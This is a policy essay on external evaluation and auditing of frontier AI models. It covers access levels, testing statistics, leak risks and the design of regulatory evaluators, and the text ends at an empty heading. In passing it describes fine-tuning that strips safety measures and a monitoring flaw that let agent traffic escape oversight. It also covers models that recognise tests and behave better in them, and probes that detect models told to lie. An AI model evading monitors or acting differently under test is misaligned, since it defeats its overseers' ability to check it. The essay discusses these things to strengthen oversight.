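Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full reasoning trace may show that a model knew how to write an attack and withheld it, or that it gave up because a tool in the test was broken. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends using traces to distinguish refusals and poor performance from real limits on ability. However, a trace is text the model generates, and it may not accurately describe the model's computation. Casper and colleagues cited research in which models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match their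 actual reasoning.

With white-box access, testers can compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input would change the output, and use them to search for an input that defeats the safeguards instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further on their own examples) to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. In experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models.

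Testers with white-box access can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Testers without that access can only collect answers and look for a pattern, but those who have it can check whether anything in the model's activations differs between conservative and liberal users. If nothing does, the model has no basis for treating them differently. Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for reading activations are imperfect, so a search may find no difference only because the tool was too weak.

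Officials could use training records to check whether the developer trained the model on attack code or on the questions in a published test. Researchers with access to widely used data sets have found child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Testers still have to query the model to find out what it learned, because the records show only what went into it.

Some risks lie in the systems around a model. In March 2026 one employee of METR, the independent evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The employee found a flaw that no test of the model alone would have found. Changing a single setting could cause an agent's traffic to be misclassified, making it much less likely to be monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called the flaw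 "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Working on site doesn't guarantee useful access, though. After the Hugging Face intrusion, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They could read what the agents had done but couldn't test whether the model would do the same again.

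### The dispute over black-box audits

As far as the public knew in 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mostly with black-box access. In a paper published that year, which surveys other people's experiments and reports none of its own, Casper and colleagues conclude that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny, and that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had.

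The paper's evidence is stronger for some kinds of model than for others. Gradient attacks work very well on image-recognition models, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. They are harder to apply to text, which comes in separate units. One of the paper's examples also partly supports the view that black-box access can be enough. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with full access to an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. A black-box tester can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access, at least while open models resemble closed ones closely enough.

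Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It carries fewer risks than deeper access, and auditors can use the same method however the developer built the system. They also say that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because the guarantee fails if the model or its developer treats testers differently from customers. Their position is still compatible with the claim that black-box access is insufficient, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. The disagreement is about when a regulator should ask for more, and the review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still finds little consensus on protocols for outside evaluations.

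Charnock and colleagues' January paper offers a scale. The EU's code of practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access without saying what that means, so the paper proposes three levels, each including everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, reasoning traces, versions without safeguards | Outline of training data and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
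| 2 | Probabilities of possible outputs, fine-tuning on the tester's data, filter responses | Details of the developer's own evaluation methods; at least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| 3 | Activations, gradients, full access to filters | Detailed training data, full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Even the lowest level allows a generous amount of time by recent standards. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them AISI, had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for the highest level rested on experiments with open models. These experiments are good evidence that the methods work, but not that an outside team could use them well on an unfamiliar system within a month.

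### What access, queries and computing power are worth

A developer that refuses to show its model's activations might offer a million free queries instead. Charnock and colleagues doubted that one kind of access could replace another, because some hidden flaws are easy to find by examining a model's internals but very hard to find by querying it. Goyal, Cen and Ho ran an experiment on a version of this question.

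The researchers simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes. Each probe learned to perform an audit task under three limits: how much of the model's internals it could access, how many queries or answers it could use, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination of limits 64 times and mapped the scores.

For a combination of resources *r*, *P(r)* is the best score that any of Goyal and colleagues' probe designs achieved. A line can be drawn through all the combinations with the same *P(r)*. Where an auditor can move along this line by giving up access and adding queries, the two are interchangeable, and the slope gives the exchange rate. *P(r)* is a lower bound on the best possible score, because a better design might score higher with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues do not derive a general formula for the exchange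 rate, which they expect to vary between tasks. It varied a great deal between the three they tried.

To measure unfairness, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

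One experiment tested whether probes could catch a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured success by the probability that a probe would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's final predictions, probes scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers added roughly another 0.11.

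The researchers tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which were instructed to lie in some of their answers. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts.

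The result on dishonest developers matters most for a regulator, because a larger query allowance may not help at all if officials suspect a company of doctoring its answers. The lie-detection result suggests a way to limit the intrusion, because officials who need only one layer of activations have no reason to demand the weights.

The lie detectors, however, work much less well on kinds of lie they were not trained on. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and on one new kind they did no better than chance. More training data often made them worse on new kinds, probably because they learned the peculiarities of one sort of lie. This is a serious weakness, because a real regulator would not know in advance how a model might deceive it. The unfairness and dishonesty experiments also used tiny models with five inputs,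 so the exchange rates are unlikely to carry over to a frontier model. Even so, a law that fixes one level of access for every evaluation will probably allow too much for some and too little for others.

### Why ruling out rare failures takes so many tests

Even with good access, testers need a surprisingly large number of queries to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

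(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If a system completes n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 approximates the negative natural logarithm of 0.05. After 100 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, they need about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 474,000 if one test fails.

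At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a nerve agent.

Running 300,000 tests takes 15 days at 20,000 queries a day, which fits within the code of practice's 20 business days. It takes 300 days at 1,000 queries a day.

Testing agents takes far longer. If each test has an agent work for half an hour, 300,000 tests would take 17 years run one after another, or about 12 days with 500 copies running at once. At $2 a test, the computing would cost $600,000. A person who spent one minute judging each result would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Testers would therefore use another model as the judge, but if it missed half of the failures, they would need twice as many tests.

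Access to a model's internals can reduce the number of outputs testers need to sample. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, they can calculate, for example, that a harmful opening line has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing, and they don't have to keep sampling until it does. This works only for outputs they thought to look for.

#### Chosen tests

The 3/*n* rule applies to tests drawn at random from the requests the model will receive in use. Most safety testers instead choose the requests they think most likely to cause trouble, which can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If all of a model's dangerous failures occur in the 1% of requests that concern chemistry, an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means a rate of 1 in 1,000 among chemistry requests. Testers can rule that out with 3,000 chemistry tests without a failure, instead of 300,000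 tests drawn from all requests.

The saving depends on the testers being right about where the failures are. If some failures occur when people ask about gardening, 3,000 chemistry tests without a failure won't reveal them. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

If testers choose 5,000 attacks to try and one works, they have proved that a weakness exists, but they haven't measured how often ordinary users will encounter it. For misuse, the existence of the weakness may be what matters, because criminals also choose their requests, and an attack that works once can soon become common if it spreads online. A regulator therefore needs large random samples to assess the risk of accidents, and skilled attackers with plenty of time to assess the risk of misuse.

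### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but a model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Tests often look artificial, with details such as an oddly convenient password or a company that has no history. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested.

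Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. If testers run 300,000 tests and see no failures, only 30,000 of those tests are informative, so they can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 but not one above 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, testers learn only how it behaves in tests, however many more of the same kind they run.

This makes good results less reliable than bad ones. If a model attacks a waterworks in a simulation, officials learn that it is capable of such an attack, even if it detected that the waterworks was fake. If it doesn't attack, they can't be sure why. A company will still advertise an official pass, and the public may trust the result more because a government ran the test.

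Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. They can also search the model's reasoning traces or activations for signs that it recognises a test, which is another argument for deeper access. None of these methods is certain to work. A regulator that publishes a result should at least state what access its testers had, how many tests they ran and whether they found signs that the model recognised the tests.

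### What can leak

Giving outsiders access to a model can lead to leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the full weights on a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, they rated the risks of eight types of access in an Access–Risk Matrix. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A dash in the table means they gave no rating.

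| Type of access | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
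| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The full matrix also includes ratings for the theft of login credentials and the use of a model to cause harm. Black-box access is less safe than commonly assumed. Someone with enough queries can train a rival model on the answers (distillation) and learn which requests get past the safeguards. Evaluation results are also sensitive, because a report that lists a model's known weaknesses is useful to an attacker even if it contains none of the model's code.

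The ability to change a model's internals has the worst ratings overall. This access includes fine-tuning, one of the best ways to find hidden abilities, so making a test more thorough can make it less secure. A developer can reduce the danger by giving testers a separate copy of the model and deleting it afterwards. Tampering with the copy would then harm nobody unless the altered copy escaped.

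Hurel and colleagues stress that the ratings are only indicative, and Google supported the project. The ratings cover private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators. A regulator with access to several companies' models would be a bigger target for spies, but some governments have classified facilities and vetted staff that a small testing firm could not afford.

### How to let testers in without letting weights out

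Developers can let testers run white-box methods without giving them a copy of the model. Testers send instructions to the developer's servers, which run them and return the results, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access. The results are a security risk because some combinations of internal values would let a clever recipient reconstruct the weights. Researchers have already extracted part of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. Somebody therefore has to decide which results testers may receive, and a developer with something to hide could use security as an excuse to withhold them. Casper and colleagues suggest a neutral process to settle such disputes.

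Alternatively, testers can work on the developer's premises. Credentials don't have to cross the internet, and the developer can require company laptops, lock the testers' phones away and check what they take out. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements elsewhere. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not remove copies.

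Having testers work on site protects a model's weights better than it protects the developer's ideas. A tester may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product or learn a training method that would be very valuable to a rival. Companies can keep testers away from unrelated work, and the law can restrict where testers work next. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A tester under such a rule might pose less risk than the developer's own engineers, who can often move straight to a competitor.

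For remote testing, Hurel and colleagues recommend secured computing environments that block exports, hardware security keys, and credentials that expire automatically. They also recommend vetting staff, giving testers only the access their task requires, and destroying data afterwards. Many of these measures are ordinary good practice and would hardly affect the quality of a test, but logging could affect it.

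### Hidden tests and security logs

Hurel and colleagues want developers to review the pattern of testers' queries, and developers and evaluators to jointly log and review sessions. This is sensible security, because someone using stolen credentials looks like a tester until somebody examines the account's activity. But a developer that can read the queries could also train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

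Even accidental leaks of test questions into training are a real problem. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked questions in the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. A regulator that suspects a company of breaking the law can't rely on its promise not to keep logs.

The European rule on disabling logs protects the test at some cost to security. Trask and colleagues propose a technical solution that hides the test from the developer and the weights from the tester:

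1. The two sides agree on software to run inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it.
2. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software, and each side checks that it matches what they agreed.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided those parts can use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
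5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The encryption-based method was tried on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, using unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Earlier work suggests that the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed. In practice, the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

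The pilot shows that the method can work, but a regulator would want stronger guarantees. An enclave keeps its contents secret as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the fingerprint, and many of the researchers work there. The testers also accepted that some of Google's code would go uninspected because it was too difficult to open. A regulator testing a company it distrusted would need someone else to run the machine and check the software. The largest models also need many machines at once, a setup Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

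Both sides must approve the code before it runs, so the method suits a fixed list of questions better than an attack that changes with each answer. It also doesn't replace a security log. It keeps the weights away from the tester, but someone still has to receive the answers, and a dishonest tester could use them for distillation.

Simpler measures could ease the conflict in the meantime. For example, a developer can measure how much data leaves its servers without reading it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, while a test that produces 300,000 answers of 4,000 characters each sends out about 1.2 gigabytes. An alarm set at 10 gigabytes would not go off during the test, but it would go off long before anyone could copy all the weights. The Commission could let the developer keep this monitoring on, because it reveals almost nothing about the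 questions.

A meter would not catch distillation, which looks like a large test from the outside. Someone has to read the queries to detect it, but that need not be the developer. An independent custodian could keep the full log sealed and open it if there were signs of theft, or give it to the developer once the regulator had retired the questions. The custodian would hold a record of every weakness the testers had found, so it would need security as good as the developer's.

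## Who should carry out the evaluation

Almost everyone who wants outside evaluations wants them to be independent, but they often leave open what would make them so. ARI (2026), the campaign group that published September's coalition letter to the Senate, did not specify who should select or pay the auditors it wanted. An evaluator's independence depends largely on who chooses, pays, instructs and can dismiss it. Four arrangements were in force or under discussion by December 2026:

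| | European Union | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | AI Office staff or experts | Government staff inside the company | Licensed private firms | External auditors |
| Who chooses them | Commission | Government | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer |
| Who pays | Commission | Government | Developer | Developer |
| Who instructs them | Commission | Government | The firm follows a plan that government has approved | Developer, by contract |
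| Who can dismiss them | Commission | Government | Government can revoke the licence; the developer can change firms | Developer |

### Officials and appointed experts in the EU

Article 4 of the implementing regulation gives the European Commission several ways to find outside experts to test a model for the AI Office. It can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list of those it accepts, use an ordinary procurement procedure, or directly appoint members of the Act's scientific panel. Direct appointment is quick, but the panel also sends the alerts that can lead to an evaluation. Nothing in the article prevents the Commission from appointing someone who has already voted to send an alert about the same model, and a developer could fairly object that this person had made up their mind.

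Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and keep the developer's secrets.

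The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or whose security is inadequate. It may also do so if a developer's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. That is a high standard, and the Commission doesn't have to dismiss the expert even if the developer meets it.

In the Future of Life Institute's response to the Commission's draft, Uuk called the independence rules weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry within the past three years, and its rules also cover unpaid advisory roles. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five years, including investments and research funding. Uuk objected that the draft focused on contracts and so missed other forms of dependence, such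 as research grants, access to a developer's computing power and seats on advisory boards.

The final regulation added the declarations of interest and the grounds for dismissal that Uuk had asked for, but not the 12-month ban he wanted on experts taking jobs with developers after an appointment. This omission is important because an expert who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to evaluate it leniently.

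Uuk would nevertheless relax the rules on past jobs until August 2028, because so few people outside the industry know how to test these models. An engineer could leave Anthropic in January 2027 and start evaluating its models in February, as long as no ties remained. Under the rules that would apply after August 2028, an engineer leaving Anthropic would have to wait a year before evaluating any developer's models. For two more years, the Commission would take the engineer's past at Anthropic into account only for evaluations of Anthropic's models. The exemption would apply when the Commission most needs to establish its credibility, but a strict rule might leave it with nobody to appoint.

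### Resident evaluators

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the evaluators would test models before companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. Maloy described the bill as bringing in "an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

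Resident evaluators can notice things they would not have known to ask about, such as a test that a manager cancels to meet a launch date. METR's employee found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system within three weeks, and a permanent evaluator would have much longer to learn how a company works.

The government would employ the residents, so a developer could not replace one who caused trouble. But it could still make the job difficult by being slow to explain code, grant permissions and invite the resident to meetings. Residents who depend on the developer's goodwill may also complain only about serious problems, and gradually stop regarding some problems as serious.

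The AI Office's version of the idea would use independent outsiders rather than officials. If the developer selected and paid them, they would have the same access as a resident official but not the same job security.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. That delay looks long given the pace of AI development, but a government would need much of it to recruit and vet people who could carry out the evaluations.

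### Licensed verification organisations

Two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to audit developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, describes the arrangement in detail. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan has since produced a revised version that still relies on IVOs. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined the new one.

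The July text would require two kinds of outside check. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its safety framework. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the largest companies would need both.

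A firm seeking a licence would have to show a new under secretary of commerce that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The developer would then choose an IVO from the licensed firms and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether those fixes were adequate. The government would receive these responses within 30 days of the original report.

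Officials could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and could apparently choose a different licensed firm to do it. This is one of the better safeguards in the bill, because an IVO that expects somebody to repeat its work has a reason to do it properly. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

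The bill gives an IVO a harder task than an ordinary audit. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance that the model helps someone build a weapon. Technical tests can inform that judgement but aren't enough to settle it, and it is odd to leave the decision to a private firm that the developer has selected.

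An IVO would also face conflicting incentives. The government would have to revoke the IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This would discourage careless approval. But catastrophic failures are rare and may take years to appear, while an annoyed developer can leave at the end of its contract. The bill's section on verification does not bar developers from replacing a strict IVO with a lenient one, although the under secretary's regulations could.

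The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection makes practical sense, because few firms would accept the work if one mistake could make them liable for a pandemic. But it would also remove one of the usual penalties for negligent auditing, leaving licensing as the main safeguard against it.

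In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An IVO reviewing a decision months later depends on what people wrote down when they made it. The July text requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but this is of little use if nobody recorded the decision.

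### Auditors hired by the developer

American developers have promised to hire auditors without waiting for Congress. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, to form internal safety-monitoring teams by the same date, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. Anthropic had made its own arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September.

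The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, which gave the companies four weeks to hire auditors. That is enough time to sign a contract but hardly enough to compare firms, agree on access and check for conflicts of interest. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm on 31 December for a narrow review that lasted until the following winter.

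The accord could be more useful if it specified how thorough an audit had to be. It could do so with the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose:

| Level | What it requires | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
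| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and scrutiny of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

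An auditor at AAL-1 might confirm that a model refused dangerous requests in a test the company helped set up. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch and interview the engineers. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had kept a second set of results hidden. Readers of an audit report need to know its level, because otherwise they may assume the auditor checked whether the company was lying.

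Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that evaluate or certify products and could gain from more auditing. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several would place restrictions on auditors.

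Making audits compulsory would not by itself make auditors independent. Illinois requires audits of large developers, but the developer hires and pays the auditor. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to lower their standards as they compete to give their customers the least trouble. He thinks only the uncertain threat of lawsuits would then discourage companies from choosing an auditor that approves them without real scrutiny. He proposes federal rules on licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit. The FRONTIER Act would provide such rules, but its immunity for IVOs would weaken the threat of lawsuits.

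News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want to make audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. In Massachusetts, the state Senate passed a provision in July that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill doesn't include it. The bill will expire if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

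### The supply of evaluators

All four arrangements need people who can test frontier models, and such people are scarce. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

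Thirty-six people could evaluate one model in depth, or several superficially. They could not staff resident teams on the scale of American bank supervision, because three companies alone would require at least 45 people. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but its own staff would still have to choose and supervise them and understand their results.

In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Bullock. It would also have moved CAISI out of NIST, which is not a regulator, and put it in charge of licensing IVOs. Half of the money would pay for 125 staff at $400,000 each, including overheads, and the other half for about 80 rounds of 300,000 agent tests each, at $600,000 a round. That would be a serious testing programme, though Congress would still have to provide the money after authorising it.

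The American proposal is ambitious mainly by comparison with CAISI's current resources, since Britain's AISI already works on a similar scale. Private IVOs would reduce the number of testers the government needed, but they would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the government and the developers. This competition could raise salaries faster than it increased the number of evaluators.

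### Pay, careers and tools

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It doesn't require bribery, and the people involved may not notice it happening. Private evaluators can be captured in the same way.

Pay is the most obvious cause. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one over a disputed audit. An IVO would have far fewer clients, because only a handful of developers are large enough to need one. If six developers divided their work evenly among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from this work. The FRONTIER Act's rules on compliance audits ban tying an auditor's fee to the result, but this would not remove the pressure, because the auditor's next contract could still depend on the result.

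Government staff can also have conflicts of interest. They have no clients to lose, but they may want jobs at developers that pay several times as much. Waiting periods before joining a developer help, but they make public service less attractive to people who expect to return to industry. A one-year wait is a larger sacrifice in AI than in banking because a specialist's knowledge goes out of date faster.

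Evaluators can also depend on the developer's tools. A developer that supplies the computing power for a test, or the model that judges the answers, can influence what the evaluator is able to find, even unintentionally. An evaluator that builds its methods around one company's software may also hesitate to criticise that company for fear of losing access. Uuk warns that regulators and researchers lose independence when they rely on the same few firms for data, computing power and expertise. Government funding for computers and testing software may therefore protect independence as much as a rule about shareholdings would.

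### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Plant owners must give inspectors office space and the same access as regular employees, and may not announce the inspectors' arrival to staff. The NRC limits how long an inspector stays at one site, partly to prevent inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect.

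These rules show that a regulator can obtain broad, continuing access to a dangerous private facility without taking it over. But resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant that had them, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of metal lining to hold in the pressurised coolant.

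The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but allowed it to run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the owner had influenced this decision, though the NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, the failure of independence happened at headquarters, so rotating the resident inspectors would not have prevented it.

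A nuclear reactor has a licensed design, and inspectors can compare its pressure, temperature and corrosion with written limits. But an evaluator inside an AI company would have few agreed limits to apply, and the model might change several times in the interval between two reactor inspections. Resident inspectors can also usefully tell one nuclear plant how another maintains its pumps, but telling a competitor how Anthropic trains its models could give that competitor a large advantage. Rotating residents between AI developers, the natural way to prevent capture, would therefore increase the risk of leaks.

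### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the United States delegated much of the checking to the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed private engineers to certify parts of aircraft on its behalf. When the FAA approved the 737 MAX, many of the people who did this work were Boeing employees whom the company had selected for the role.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An investigation by the House transportation committee, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the program activated by mistake, a delay that could be catastrophic in flight. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew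 about the test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

Key FAA officials also approved the aircraft without fully understanding a change Boeing had made during development, which made MCAS more powerful. An agency that delegates most of the detailed work gradually loses the ability to see what its delegates have missed. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who would act on its behalf.

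The accord's auditors would be more independent than Boeing's engineers in that they would work for a separate firm. But they would owe their duties to the developer under a private contract, while Boeing's engineers at least had a formal duty to the FAA. IVOs would come closer to a sound form of delegation, since they would be separate firms that reported directly to the government and needed its licence.

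Aviation is also an imperfect guide because the FAA had decades of engineering knowledge and detailed standards before it delegated much of the work. An AI regulator that relied on IVOs from the start might never acquire that knowledge. Aviation failures are also easier to investigate, because crashes happen in public and investigators can usually recover the wreckage. If an AI evaluator approved a model that later helped someone carry out an attack, it might be hard to establish that the model had been involved, and AI evaluators would then learn less from their mistakes than aviation regulators do.

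### Payment without choice

Industry funding is less of a problem if the industry can't decide who receives it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies can't choose a different regulator. AI legislation could adopt the same principle by charging developers a fee, pooling the money and having the regulator assign an independent verification organization (IVO) to each company. The IVO would then have no reason to please a particular developer to win its next contract.

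The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a registration fee to cover the cost of running the register. Extending that fee to cover verification would be a modest administrative change, though developers would probably resist losing their choice of IVO. Some of their complaints would be fair, since a regulator might assign an IVO that did not understand a company's systems or that also worked for a rival. Allowing developers to object to a specific assignment, with reasons, would deal with most of these cases.

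The risk under this arrangement would be that IVOs favour the regulator rather than the developer. An IVO that depends on officials for all its work may tell them what they want to hear, a particular concern if the government is hostile to one company. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, report each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry. If officials assigned the work, that report would also need to cover independence from the regulator.

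### The dispute over effective altruism

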